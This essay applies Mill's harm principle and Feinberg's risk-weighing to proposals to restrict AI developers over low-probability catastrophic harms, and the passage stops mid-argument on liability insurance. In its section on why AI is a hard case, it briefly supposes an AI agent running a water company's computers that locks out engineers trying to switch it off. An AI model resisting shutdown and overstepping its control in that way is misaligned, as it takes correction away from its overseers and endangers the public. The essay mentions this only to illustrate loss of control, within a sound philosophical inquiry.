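# Mill's Harm Principle and Low-Probability Catastrophic Harm from AI

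## The harm principle and the AI risks it is asked to judge

The harm principle is a rule about when a society may force its members to do something or stop doing it. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that the only purpose that can justify using power over competent adults against their will is "to prevent harm to others". Philosophers and lawyers have argued over the rule ever since, including in disputes about prostitution and pornography. A newer dispute is about artificial intelligence. Some researchers and officials fear that advanced AI systems could help people kill on a large scale or could slip out of human control. These harms may be very unlikely, and nobody can say with much confidence how unlikely. The dispute is over whether such improbable but enormous harms entitle a state to restrict the people who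 build AI systems or release them to the public.

### What the rule allows and forbids

Mill had in mind both legal penalties and the "moral coercion" of public opinion, meaning the pressure of neighbours' disapproval. The argument about AI is mostly about law, so coercion here means a restriction backed by a legal penalty. It can be as light as a duty to report test results to a regulator or as heavy as a ban. Advice, warnings and pleading are not coercion, and Mill was happy for people to use them on one another.

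He ruled out coercing adults for their own good. So-called AI companion apps, which offer conversation and company, make a handy test. They have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of increased loneliness, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts that governments commissioned after a summit in 2023. An adult who grows lonelier with such an app has, so far, harmed only himself. Mill's rule forbids the state to take the app away on that ground. (Children are another matter, since Mill meant the rule for adults.)

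Mill also did not accept offence as a reason to restrict liberty. Someone might be disgusted that other people choose to read machine-written poetry, but Mill thought such a feeling was no more comparable to the readers' own attachment to the poetry than a thief's desire for a purse is to the owner's desire to keep it. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* argues that Mill counted certain adverse effects on others as no harm at all, rather than as slight harms that liberty outweighs. He was not entirely consistent, because he also let the law stop public indecency, but that exception does not affect how his principle applies to mass death.

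Harm, then, means damage to people's interests, but scholars disagree about which interests count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* reads Mill as saying that a harm must set back an important interest to which the victim has a right. The paper *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* takes the broader view that violating a right is enough for harm but not necessary. Both accounts include the interest in staying alive.

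### Jurisdiction first, then justification

In chapter V of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that only "damage, or probability of damage" to other people's interests can justify interference by society, but he warns readers not to conclude that such damage always justifies it. His example is a competitive examination. The candidate who comes first takes a place that somebody else wanted, and is part of the reason the loser's months of work were wasted. Mill nevertheless thought that society should leave the winner alone, because people in general do better when they can pursue their aims without worrying about losses of this sort. He thought society should step in only against fraud, treachery or force.

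Applying Mill's principle takes two steps. The first is to determine whether the conduct harms or endangers others. If it does, it falls within society's jurisdiction, so the state may restrict it but need not. The second is to determine whether restricting it would serve the general welfare. Mill thought society should sometimes hold back even when it has jurisdiction, because people sometimes act better when left to their own discretion and because control can produce greater evils than it prevents. He also counted every restraint as an evil in itself, so any restriction has to do enough good to outweigh that evil.

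The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. A young writer who loses commissions to a cheaper AI system suffers a real loss, as the losing candidate does, but on Mill's reasoning that loss alone would not justify banning the system.

Interpreters dispute why Mill thinks society should not interfere when a candidate loses a fair competition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Mill should deny that the candidate was harmed in the relevant sense, since she had a right to compete fairly for the place but no right to the place itself. According to *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, the loss is a harm, and society has the authority to interfere but good reason not to. The second reading fits the passage better, because Mill needs a case in which there is harm but interference is still wrong.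 The disagreement hardly matters for catastrophes, because the victims of a power-grid attack, for example, have not merely lost a fair competition.

On Mill's account, AI companies fall within society's jurisdiction even if they only sell a product. He called trade a social act because whoever sells to the public affects other people's interests. He favoured free trade, but on the separate ground that it delivers cheaper and better goods.

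The legal philosopher James Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, classifies Mill's rule as a constraint, meaning a necessary but not sufficient condition for permissible coercion. He contrasts it with the principle of the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom preventing harm is always a good reason for coercion but not the only possible one. Edwards also reads Mill's constraint as one about the lawmaker's purpose. If this reading is right, the constraint is easy to meet, because a legislator who sincerely wants to prevent an AI catastrophe meets it however remote the catastrophe is, and even if the law would not work. The serious disagreement must therefore be about something else, and much of it is about what "probability" means.

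Mill put no number on that word. Chapter IV uses a phrase that sounds more demanding, "a definite risk of damage", but he did not explain how definite a risk must be or how the two phrases fit together.

### Why AI is a hard case

The harms people fear from AI could arise in different ways. Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system, for example if a criminal group uses one to write code that shuts down a national power grid. Loss of control is harm that an AI system does by acting against the intentions of those responsible for it, for example if an AI agent running a water company's computers locks out the engineers who try to switch it off and leaves a city without water. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" more narrowly, for scenarios in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.) *Why Corporate Regulation Cannot Safeguard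 Against AI Existential Risks*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, similarly distinguishes unintended consequences from deliberate misuse, and treats misuse as the more pressing threat.

For a follower of Mill, the difference affects whom the law may coerce. In misuse cases, the attacker does the harm and the developer has supplied a tool. Some interpreters hold that Mill allows coercion only of people whose own conduct causes harm. One of them, Mark Tunick, narrows this to the proximate cause, roughly the person whose act leads to the harm with no other responsible person in between. On his view, a law against releasing a dangerous model seems to target the wrong person.

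*J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* answers with Mill's own examples. Mill would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, although criminals presumably commit the crimes that a sober policeman might have stopped. In a letter of 1868 he urged stronger action against receivers of stolen goods, arguing that there could be no professional thieves without them. An AI developer is less directly involved in the crime than a receiver, who generally knows that the goods are stolen. But being less directly involved does not by itself exempt the developer from the law. The problem is smaller for loss of control, since there may be no human attacker between the developer and the damage.

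Catastrophic harm means mass death, or damage on a national or global scale. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, and one that killed everyone would be the extreme case, extinction. Either could come from misuse of AI or from loss of control over it. Mill, writing about opinions, rested his confidence in human judgment on people's ability to correct their errors through discussion and experience. Survivors of the smaller pandemic could change the law and try not to repeat the mistake, but extinction would leave nobody to correct it.

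Mill's examples of danger, an unsafe bridge and the sale of poisons, involve familiar hazards. No AI system has yet caused mass death, so nobody can use past cases to estimate how often releasing a powerful model would do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that evidence about risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, but may leave people exposed to severe harm if they wait for conclusive data.

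People dispute the probability itself because there is no record to settle the matter. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It remains difficult to assess how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would stop those novices anyway.

Consent raises a different difficulty. Mill left people free to do things that affect others if those others agree freely and without deception. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a boxer with a broken nose has no complaint against his opponent because he accepted the risk when he entered the ring. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have not accepted the risk. A farmer who has never used a chatbot could still die in a pandemic that a chatbot helped to start. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil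 made the point in economic terms on the AI safety podcast AXRP, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). When OpenAI sells a product to a customer, he argued, the price does not reflect the risk that the product will harm someone else.

Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it brings the conduct within society's jurisdiction, but does not by itself settle whether society should restrict it. Every driver exposes pedestrians to a chance of death without asking them, and few people conclude that the state should ban cars.

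Weil proposes making whoever causes harm pay for it, which should lead them to take the right amount of care. For ordinary harms, this should appeal to anyone who values liberty, since it lets people act and charges them for the damage. But liability cannot cover a catastrophe that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to sue or collect damages. The prospect of paying would therefore not deter a developer who foresees this.

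### How much risk, and who must prove it

People who accept all of this can still disagree about how much risk is enough to justify coercion. The expected harm of an outcome is its probability multiplied by its size, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths amounts to a thousand expected deaths. On the expected-harm view, a graver harm can justify coercion at a lower probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presumes that Mill's principle should work this way, but notes that Mill never addressed the question. On the threshold view, a risk below some level of probability or definiteness cannot justify coercion, however grave the harm. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, leans toward the threshold view. It asks how much individual liberty people should give up because of AI risk, and argues for dismissing low-confidence, long-range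 forecasts.

The burden of proof is a separate matter, and determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, sets out two opposite defaults for new technology. Under the precautionary principle (a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious threat before science has established it), governments set limits or bans in advance. Under "permissionless innovation", they let developers go ahead and intervene mostly after problems arise. The article favours permissionless innovation for AI because precaution could deprive people of life-saving benefits. That default requires those who would restrict AI to show that it is dangerous, whereas a strong version of precaution requires those who create the risk to show that it is acceptably safe.

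These two disputes are easy to confuse because people alarmed about AI often want small probabilities to count and developers to bear the burden of proof. To see the difference, suppose a company plans to release a model that might help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people, and a ban would remove the risk. Suppose also that the benefits of a ban outweigh its drawbacks if it prevents at least a thousand expected deaths, and that people who hold the threshold view disregard any risk below 1 in 100. Experts give a range of probabilities for the epidemic. The decision depends on the low end of that range if the state must prove danger and on the high end if the company must prove safety.

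| View of risk, and who must prove | Experts' range: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20 | Experts' range: 1 in 500 to 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm; the state must prove danger | Release | Ban |
| Expected harm; the company must prove safety | Ban | Ban |
| Threshold; the state must prove danger | Release | Release |
| Threshold; the company must prove safety | Ban | Release |

If experts' estimates of the risk range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20, the expected deaths range from 100 to 50,000, and the burden of proof decides the outcome under either view of risk. If the estimates range only from 1 in 500 to 1 in 200, the burden of proof doesn't affect the outcome under either view. The expected deaths are between 2,000 and 5,000, which is enough to justify a ban under the expected-harm view, but every estimate is below 1 in 100, so a ban is not justified under the threshold view.

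All four combinations are coherent, including the two that get less attention. Someone can hold that a tiny chance of an enormous harm justifies a ban, and still require the state to produce good evidence for it. Someone else can put the whole burden of proof on the company, but forbid the state to interfere once the company has shown that the risk is below the threshold, no matter how many lives are at stake.

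## What Mill wrote about danger: the unsafe bridge and the sale of poisons

Mill put no number on the probability that would justify coercion, but in chapter V of *On Liberty* he discussed several cases in which there is danger but nobody has yet been hurt. The best known is a man crossing an unsafe bridge. Mill raised it while discussing the sale of poisons, as part of a wider question about how far the state may limit liberty to prevent crimes and accidents. The bridge case is easy to misapply to AI because the man who decides to cross is the only person in danger.

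### The man on the bridge

Mill thinks that a public officer, or anyone else, who sees a person about to cross an unsafe bridge may seize him and turn him back, but the example includes several conditions.

The bridge "had been ascertained to be unsafe", so someone has already found it dangerous, and a rumour about rotten timbers would not be enough. Mill does not explain who must have found this out or how. Although a real bridge in bad repair might hold nine walkers out of ten, Mill writes as though the walker is sure to fall, and he goes on to contrast this example with cases in which the outcome is uncertain.

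There is also no time to warn the walker. If a shout could warn him in time, the officer would have no reason to grab him.

Finally, the walker does not want to fall into the river. Mill writes here that liberty consists in doing what one desires, so the officer who drags the walker back does not really infringe his liberty. Mill can therefore approve of the seizure without giving up his rule against coercing adults for their own good.

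Mill then considers a bridge that might be unsafe, where there is "only a danger of mischief". The onlooker may warn the walker but may not stop him, unless the walker is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. Antal Szerletics, in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity*, reports that commentators usually class Mill as a moderate opponent of paternalism because he allows exceptions for people who cannot make an informed decision.

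Mill thinks the officer should only warn the walker, because nobody else can judge whether the walker's motive for crossing is worth the risk. If a bridge collapses under one walker in fifty, a doctor hurrying to a dying patient might sensibly accept those odds, while a man out for a stroll would be foolish to. The officer may know far more about the timbers than either of them, but he doesn't know why they are crossing or how much it matters to them. Once he has told them the odds, they are better placed to decide than he is.

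### When the bridge would fall on a boat

This reasoning depends on the walker risking only himself. Mill writes of a person "exposing himself" to danger. In chapter III, he argues that people should be free to act on their opinions, but only "at their own risk and peril", a condition he calls indispensable.

Suppose a carter wants to drive a loaded wagon over the doubtful bridge while a crowded passenger boat is passing underneath, and the bridge will fall on the boat if it collapses. The carter knows what the trip is worth to him, perhaps a day's pay, but he has no special knowledge of what the passengers' lives are worth to them, and no authority to risk their lives for his delivery. Warning him achieves little, since he may already know the odds and accept them. Warning the passengers helps only if they can get out of the way. Mill's reason for letting the doctor cross therefore doesn't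 apply to the carter, even if the bridge is equally likely to collapse under either of them.

This does not mean the officer should stop the carter. Every wagon that crosses a bridge puts the boats below at some tiny risk, and if any risk were enough to justify stopping a wagon, none could cross a river with traffic on it. The officer would have to consider how likely the collapse is, how many people are on the boat and how much harm the delay would do. If the boat will have passed in ten minutes, he can reasonably make the carter wait even if the chance of a collapse is fairly small. If waiting means that a town goes without medicine for a month, he needs a better reason. The harm principle gives society jurisdiction over the carter's crossing, but what society should do depends on these other considerations.

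A company about to release a powerful AI model is like the carter about to drive across the bridge, and the people who could die in an attack or an accident are like the passengers. The company's directors may share the danger, as the carter does, but their willingness to risk their own lives does not entitle them to risk anyone else's. The comparison is imperfect. An engineer can inspect a bridge and work out what weight it will bear, but nobody can predict as reliably what a new model will do once millions of people can use it. The public also can't avoid a pandemic the way passengers on a river can sometimes steer clear of danger. But the public may gain a good deal from the release, just as the passengers might live in the town that needs the medicine.

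Mill's bridge example concerns dangers that people run themselves, so an opponent of AI restrictions cannot cite it to show that the state may do no more than warn people whenever a danger is uncertain. His view does protect an investor's choice to let an AI agent trade with his own savings, if he understands that he may lose them. An opponent can also fairly point out that Mill cared about the difference between certain harm and mere danger, although here he used it only to decide when an onlooker may override a person's choice about his own safety.

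The seizure on the bridge is not a precedent for blocking a release. The walker did not want to fall, so the officer served his wishes. The developer does want to release the model, so a state that forbids it really restricts his liberty and must show that it is preventing harm to others. The seizure also does not show that weak evidence is enough, because somebody had already established that the bridge was unsafe. Supporters of restrictions can cite Mill's statement that guarding against accidents is a proper job for public authority. They can also point out that his reason for only warning the walker does not apply when other people bear the risk. The passage does not give a level of probability at which the officer may stop the carter.

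### Why Mill would register poisons and not ban them

Mill's discussion of poisons is more useful for thinking about AI than his bridge example, since the person a poisoner kills did not choose the risk. Mill writes that if people bought poisons only to commit murder, the state would be right to ban making or selling them. But people also buy poisons for innocent and useful purposes, and a restriction aimed at murderers affects those buyers too.

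Arsenic, for example, was widely used for purposes other than murder. According to *Pennurth of arsenic for rat poison*, a history of the British law on arsenic, farmers used huge quantities of it to steep grain and to dip sheep, which took four pounds for every hundred sheep. Doctors also prescribed it. A ban meant to stop murderers would also have kept a farmer with 500 sheep from buying the twenty pounds he needed to dip them.

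Mill also rejects a rule that every buyer must produce a doctor's certificate, because it would make poison always expensive, and sometimes impossible, to obtain for legitimate uses. He objects only to requiring a certificate "in all cases", and he suggests an extra safeguard for buyers who have no prescription.

Mill objects to restrictions that make a product hard to get because they infringe the liberty of the buyer, not that of the producer or seller. If the state forbids a company to release an AI model, the company's lost sales are a cost to consider. But for a follower of Mill, the main objection from liberty is that a chemist or a student who would have used the model for something harmless can no longer do so.

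Mill accepts two kinds of regulation. The first is a law that makes sellers label a poison as dangerous. He thinks this does not violate liberty, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that what he has bought is poisonous. A label mostly prevents accidents, but it does not stop a murderer, who wants the poison because it is dangerous.

To guard against murder, Mill proposes a register of poison sales. He uses the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's term for this kind of record, "preappointed evidence", meaning evidence that the law requires people to create in advance in case of a later dispute. Mill's example is a contract, which the law may refuse to enforce unless the parties signed it before witnesses. For poisons, the law could require the seller to record the exact time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, and the quality and quantity sold. The seller would also have to ask what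 the poison was for and record the answer. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might require a third person to be present. These rules would delay a farmer buying arsenic by only a few minutes, and although they wouldn't stop a murderer from buying it, they would create a written record that might help to convict him.

Parliament had passed a very similar law, the *Sale of Arsenic Regulation Act 1851*, eight years before *On Liberty*. According to its preamble, the law was needed because the unrestricted sale of arsenic "facilitates the Commission of Crime". Sellers had to record the date, quantity and stated purpose of each sale, along with the buyer's name, address and occupation. Sales to strangers required a witness who knew both buyer and seller, and only adults could buy. Mill's proposal is broader because it covers any article suited to crime. Some modern AI laws, like his proposal,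 require records.

Hardly any arsenic buyers were planning to kill someone, so any one sale was very unlikely to lead to murder. Mill was still willing to legally require every seller to keep a register and every buyer to answer questions. This suggests that he thought a low probability of harm could justify coercion if the coercion was light enough. It also counts against reading his phrase "a definite risk of damage" as requiring that each restricted act be likely to cause harm.

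But someone who wants a higher standard of proof can reasonably reply that although the risk from a single sale was small, the risk from arsenic sales as a whole was well known. People had used arsenic to commit murder, and a legislator in 1851 could be practically certain that some future buyer would do it again. Nobody can be that certain that AI will cause mass death. The register therefore supports light duties against a danger that experience has established more strongly than it supports heavy duties against one still in dispute.

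A register also works mainly by making criminals afraid of being caught. That may deter a man who wants to inherit his wife's money, because the money is no use to him if he hangs. It would not deter someone who expects to die in the epidemic he is trying to start. If he succeeded, the record would identify him only after the victims had died. Mill designed the register for murders on an ordinary scale, after which the police, the courts and the rest of society still function.

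Raphael Cohen-Almagor, in *Between Autonomy and State Regulation*, argues that Mill's general statements in favour of liberty differ significantly from his specific examples, which give the government fairly wide latitude to interfere. The poisons passage supports this to some extent, since a reader who knew only the harm principle might not expect Mill to require shopkeepers to ask customers why they were buying poison.

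### Mill's warning about prevention

Mill accepted that governments should take precautions against crime as well as punish it, and said that nobody disputed this. But he thought the power to prevent crime was far easier to abuse than the power to punish it, because an official can say of almost any legitimate freedom, "and fairly too", that it makes some crime easier. Kitchen knives do help murderers, for example, and chemistry lessons do help poisoners. If making a crime easier were enough to justify a restriction, the state could restrict almost anything.

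This applies especially to general-purpose AI. A chatbot that explains how locks work can help a burglar as well as a locksmith, and one that finds flaws in software can help an attacker as well as the engineer who repairs them. An official could truthfully say that almost every improvement in such a system makes some crime easier. Punishment is limited because a court can ask whether the crime took place. But if the state blocks a model and no catastrophe follows, nobody can tell whether the restriction worked or was never needed.

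In *Mill's Applications of the Harm Principle*, the libertarian writer Bill Glod develops the warning into an argument against acting on remote possibilities. He argues that if the state stopped people on the remotest chance that they might harm others, it would probably do more harm than good, because what people do is more likely to be neutral or beneficial than harmful. This is persuasive for everyday activities, where the occasional harm is about as large as the usual benefit, but less so when the harm could be enormous. Even if an AI model will almost certainly do good, that good may not outweigh a small chance of a million deaths. Glod also worries that such a policy would let authoritarian control into every part of life. This concern does not depend on the relative size of harms and benefits, and it is harder to answer.

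Mill's warning still allows prevention, and he approves of some preventive measures immediately afterwards. But the warning is a reason to require the state to show more than that a product could help a criminal. The state might have to show, for example, that the product helps criminals much more than the tools they already have.

### The plotter, the drunkard and the angry crowd

Some of Mill's other cases give a better idea of when he thought a danger was probable enough, or close enough, to act on.

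Mill's simplest case is a person "evidently preparing to commit a crime". Mill thinks the authorities, or even a private person, may stop him before he does it. The word "evidently" limits the case to a particular person whose intentions onlookers can see. Suppose a man has bought cutting equipment and a map of an electricity substation, and is asking a chatbot how to black out a city. The police may stop him, and the chatbot company may close his account. But the case does not justify restricting the company, which is not preparing to commit a crime, and it doesn't cover a danger that comes from no identifiable plot.

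Mill goes further in the case of the violent drunkard. He thinks the law should not usually interfere with drunkenness, but he would let it place a special restriction on a man once convicted of violence while drunk, so that he could be punished merely for being drunk again. Mill does not require evidence that the man is likely to hit anyone on a given night. A single conviction is enough because it shows what drink does to this man, and the restriction does not apply to other drinkers.

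By the same reasoning, the state could put stricter rules on a developer whose earlier model had already caused serious harm than on its competitors. But for the worst catastrophes, the state cannot wait for a first offence. Glod compares the drunkard with drunk drivers. He mentions that some libertarians would not charge drunk drivers until they cause damage, but he thinks being drunk at the wheel is a different order of risk from being drunk at home. Drink-driving laws are in one way closer to what AI regulation would need, because they apply to drivers who have never hurt anybody. However, they rely on extensive evidence of what has happened when other people drove drunk. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, either for the particular developer or for developers in general.

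In chapter III, Mill says that people should be free to publish the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor, but that the law may punish someone for telling this to an excited mob outside a corn-dealer's house, or for handing it round the mob on a placard. The opinion is the same in both cases, but it is more likely to lead to violence, and sooner, when it is given to the mob. Unlike a newspaper reader, the mob has no time to cool down and hear the other side, and is in no mood to.

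Mill sets a stricter test in a footnote about encouraging the killing of tyrants. He allows punishment for instigating a specific attack only if an overt act has followed and there is at least "a probable connection" between the act and the instigation. In the corn-dealer case, he does not say that the mob must have attacked. He may have thought that a mob already at the door made the danger plain enough, but he does not explain the difference.

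A developer who wants to publish a model for anyone to download would have a weak case for comparing it to the newspaper article, even though the download isn't aimed at a particular mob and any misuse could be months away. Mill gave opinions special protection because people discover the truth by arguing about them, and he wrote that nobody pretends actions should be as free as opinions. People can answer a newspaper's false claim about corn-dealers, but if a model gives somebody working instructions for making a virus more deadly, debate won't make the instructions stop working. Imminence mattered to Mill partly because delay leaves time for discussion, so delay matters much less when discussion can't remove the danger.

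### If somebody else misuses the model

In most of these cases Mill would restrict the person who might do the damage, but when somebody misuses an AI model, the developer is not the one who does it. Ben Saunders's *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* traces the dispute about such cases to the 1970s. Some interpreters think society may restrict people only if their own conduct causes the harm, while others think it may coerce people whenever doing so would prevent harm, whoever causes it.

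Mill's wording supports both sides to some extent. The harm principle is about preventing harm, but a few lines later Mill says that the conduct to be deterred must be "calculated to produce evil to some one else", which sounds like a requirement about the restricted person's own conduct. "Calculated to" could mean "likely to" in Victorian English, so he may not have been requiring intent. Mill also says that the law may compel people to give evidence in court or to save a life, even though a witness who stays silent has not committed the crime. He counts such failures as causing evil by inaction, but he treats punishing them as an exception that requires more caution, for cases "clear enough and grave enough".

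Mark Tunick, who would limit coercion to whoever proximately causes a harm, relies heavily on evidence Mill gave to a Royal Commission in 1871 about the Contagious Diseases Acts. The Acts tried to reduce sexually transmitted disease by restricting prostitutes. Mill objected that they targeted the women, even though the women's male clients were the ones infecting people who had not consented to the risk, such as the men's wives. According to Saunders, Tunick thinks this objection makes sense only if coercion must be aimed at the proximate cause.

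Saunders replies that Mill did not rule out restrictions on the women. Mill told the Commission that if the state examined anyone, it should examine both the men and the women, or only the men. If he believed that the state may coerce only the proximate cause of a harm, he should have said that it must never examine the women. Saunders thinks Mill had other reasons to prefer examining the men. For example, Mill thought physical examinations were much more degrading for the women, and he worried that examining prostitutes would look like official approval of prostitution. Saunders also points to the footnote about tyrants, in which Mill is willing to punish the instigator as well as the killer.

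Saunders has the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether Mill exempted everyone except the proximate cause. Mill's rules for sellers also support him. A shopkeeper who sells arsenic is not the proximate cause of a murder that a customer commits with it, yet Mill would place legal duties on him, such as keeping a register. Mill would also let the state take away a publican's licence if breaches of the peace repeatedly happened because the publican connived at them or was incapable of preventing them, even though the customers do the fighting. Tunick's side could answer that keeping a register is too slight a burden to count, but losing a licence can mean losing a livelihood.

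Saunders does not claim to have proved that preventing harm is always enough to justify coercion. He allows for a middle view, on which society may coerce people in the chain of events leading to the harm, even if somebody else is the proximate cause.

The different readings matter for AI. Suppose a terrorist uses a company's model to design a pathogen and releases it. On Tunick's reading, the company seems to be beyond the law's reach, because the terrorist's free decision comes between it and the deaths. On the middle view, the company falls within society's jurisdiction, because the terrorist used its model. If preventing harm is enough, society's jurisdiction extends even to companies that contributed nothing. The state might order a rival firm whose model is safe to hand over software that detects dangerous requests.

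That last result will alarm many people who value liberty, but placing the rival under society's jurisdiction does not show that the order is justified. The middle view and the broadest one both permit the state to consider restrictions on the company whose model the terrorist used.

In chapter V, Mill discusses whether the law should punish pimps and the keepers of gambling-houses, and he hesitates over "the moral anomaly" of punishing an accessory when the principal must go free. Saunders notes that Mill may have been summarising other people's arguments here rather than stating his own. Either way, the anomaly arises because Mill thought the law had to tolerate gambling and fornication. The law does not have to tolerate a terrorist who releases a pathogen, so punishing the developer for helping would not create the same anomaly.

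The publican is a closer comparison. Mill would let the state take away a publican's licence after repeated trouble caused by his connivance or incapacity. An AI company connives if it knows criminals are using its model and lets them continue, and it is incapable in Mill's sense if it keeps trying to stop them and failing. Before there has been any trouble, Mill would let the state require that the publican be a person of "known or vouched-for respectability", which tests his character and not how much damage his customers might do.

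## The expected-harm view: weigh probability against severity

Mill's support for a register of poison sales suggests that he thought a small probability of death could justify a light restriction, but he never stated this as a general rule. Joel Feinberg did in *Harm to Others* (1984), which sets out rules for weighing the probability of a harm against its severity. These rules are open to the objection that anyone who can imagine a bad enough catastrophe can use them to justify any coercion.

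### Feinberg's rules for risk

Feinberg held that the more serious a possible harm is, the less likely it needs to be before the state may prohibit the conduct that risks it. For example, hardly anyone would want the police to stop someone from lighting a firework that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of singeing the neighbour's hedge, but if a factory has the same chance of poisoning a town's water, the town has good reason to close it until the owner fixes the fault.

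He also held that people may reasonably take greater risks when their conduct is more useful to themselves or others. An ambulance driver speeding to hospital may endanger pedestrians just as much as a teenager racing his friends, but the ambulance driver's risk is more reasonable because there is a patient in the back. The more reasonable a risk is, the weaker the case for prohibiting the conduct that creates it. Two equally dangerous AI models could therefore deserve different treatment if one designs antibiotics and the other writes advertising jingles. Edwards similarly argues that creating even a tiny risk is unjustifiable if there is little or no reason for the act and the possible harm is great.

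Feinberg's essay *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales* builds this idea into the harm principle by stating it so that it covers an "unreasonable risk of harm" as well as harm. But he did not think that risk alone, however large, justifies coercion. *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications* (Johnson, Ndlovu and colleagues, 2024) quotes his requirements that a law would probably be effective in preventing the harm, and that probably no other means would work equally well without a greater sacrifice of other values. It also notes that he presumed in favour of liberty, so anyone who wants to coerce people needs reasons that outweigh it.

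Although Feinberg's harm principle differs from Mill's, a follower of Mill can borrow his rules for risk to decide what to do about conduct that already falls within society's jurisdiction. Put as a comparison, the test is whether the first of these amounts is larger than the second:

- (probability of the harm without the law − probability with it) × size of the harm
- liberty lost + benefits lost

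Suppose a law requiring safety tests lowers the chance that a model helps someone kill a million people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 40,000. Expected deaths fall from 100 to 25, so the law prevents 75 deaths in expectation. A law that left the chance at 1 in 10,000 would prevent none, however severe the harm.

The loss of liberty is harder to quantify than the expected harm. A legislator can compare deaths with deaths, but there is no agreed way to weigh a chemist's freedom to use a model against some fraction of a life. The calculation can show that a restriction is clearly justified or clearly not, but somebody has to judge the cases in between.

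Lawmakers already take a similar approach. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) points out that the proposal for the European Union's AI Act classified systems as high-risk based on "both the severity of the possible harm and its probability of occurrence".

### Two ways to expect a hundred deaths

An AI model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people has an expected toll of 100 deaths. So does a model with a 1 in 80 million chance of killing all eight billion people now alive. If only expected deaths matter, the state should be equally willing to restrict either model.

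This view has some merit. If the million victims could be anyone, each person on Earth has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being among them when the disaster happens. Each person's overall chance of dying because of the first model is therefore 1 in 80 million, the same as for the second. Someone who cared only about her own survival would have no reason to fear one model more than the other.

But the million might all live in one city. Then each resident runs a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is 8,000 times anyone's risk from the second model, and everyone outside the city runs none. Lazar (2017) argues in *Risky Killing* that riskier killings of innocent people are worse than less risky ones, other things being equal, because they show more disrespect for the victims and do more to undermine their security. If he is right, each death in the city would be worse than a death from the second model, and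 the state should be readier to stop the first model.

Other ways of deciding under uncertainty favour stopping the second model. *Quantifying Harm* mentions several, including maximin, which compares options by their worst possible outcomes. Eight billion deaths is worse than a million, so maximin treats the second model as the greater danger. It would do the same if the chance were 1 in 80 trillion, because it ignores probability. Feinberg, by contrast, let the gravity of a harm make up for its improbability but still took probability into account. Another approach, probability weighting, lets the decision-maker give a probability more or less weight. Doubling the weight of the 1 in 80 million would count the second model's risk as 200 expected deaths. But a decision-maker who does this owes the public a stronger reason than that extinction is frightening.

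People also probably cannot tell a 1 in 80 million chance of extinction from one ten times larger or smaller. Suppose an expert thinks the true figure is either 1 in 8 million or 1 in 800 million, and can't say which is more likely. The expected deaths are 1,000 in the first case and 10 in the second. Weighting the two equally gives an average of 505, about five times the 100 expected deaths at the middle figure of 1 in 80 million. On this view, uncertainty about the probability is therefore a poor reason to treat the risk as small, though it is a better reason to distrust the whole calculation.

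If we count only people now alive, and the victims could be anyone, the two models deserve roughly the same restrictions. The case for treating extinction as special rests mainly on losses this count leaves out, such as the people who would never be born and the chance to learn from the mistake.

### The lives the same AI might save

Feinberg's point about usefulness means the same calculation has to include the good a model might do. Suppose either model also has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a drug that would save 10,000 lives a year for ten years, until something better replaces it. That is 1,000 expected lives saved, against 100 expected deaths. A permanent ban would, in expectation, lose ten times as many lives as it saved.

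A permanent ban is rarely the only choice, though. Suppose the state makes the company spend a year on safety tests, and the drug, if there is one, arrives a year late. The delay causes 100 expected deaths. If the tests remove the danger completely, the delay also prevents 100 expected deaths, and Feinberg's presumption in favour of liberty would break the tie for the company. If the tests remove only half the danger, the delay does more harm than good. But if the company can do these less effective tests in a month, the delay prevents 50 expected deaths and causes about eight, so the case for requiring them is strong.

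A restriction should be judged by the difference it makes to both harms and benefits. If a rival would find the same drug six months later, a ban on this company delays the drug by only six months. The ban also prevents almost no harm if a rival would release an equally dangerous model next week.

Many people will object that the lives saved and the lives lost belong to different people. One patient's recovery does not compensate a farmer who dies in an epidemic that the same model made possible, and a surgeon may not kill one healthy person for organs that would save five. Some philosophers therefore refuse to add up gains and losses across people, and compare individuals' complaints one at a time. This method still favors release if complaints are judged by what people stand to lose before anyone knows how things will turn out. The farmer can then complain of a 1 in 80 million chance of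 death, while a patient with a fatal illness can complain that a ban takes away a 1 in 100 chance of a cure, which is a far larger loss.

Even so, the farmer might fairly ask why the company should profit from a risk that he runs for nothing.

### Charging for the risk instead of forbidding it

Like Gabriel Weil, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares wants people to pay for the damage they do. For example, a neighbour whose factory fills the air with lead dust would have to pay for the harm instead of facing a ban.

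A problem arises when someone could cause more damage than they can afford to pay for. Ordinary liability insurance solves this by pooling money. Suppose a hundred people each have a 1% chance of causing damage worth ten times what they own. If each pays in a tenth of what they own, the pool can cover one accident, which is the expected number. Soares thinks that letting people take such risks without insurance amounts to theft, because they keep any gains while others bear the losses.

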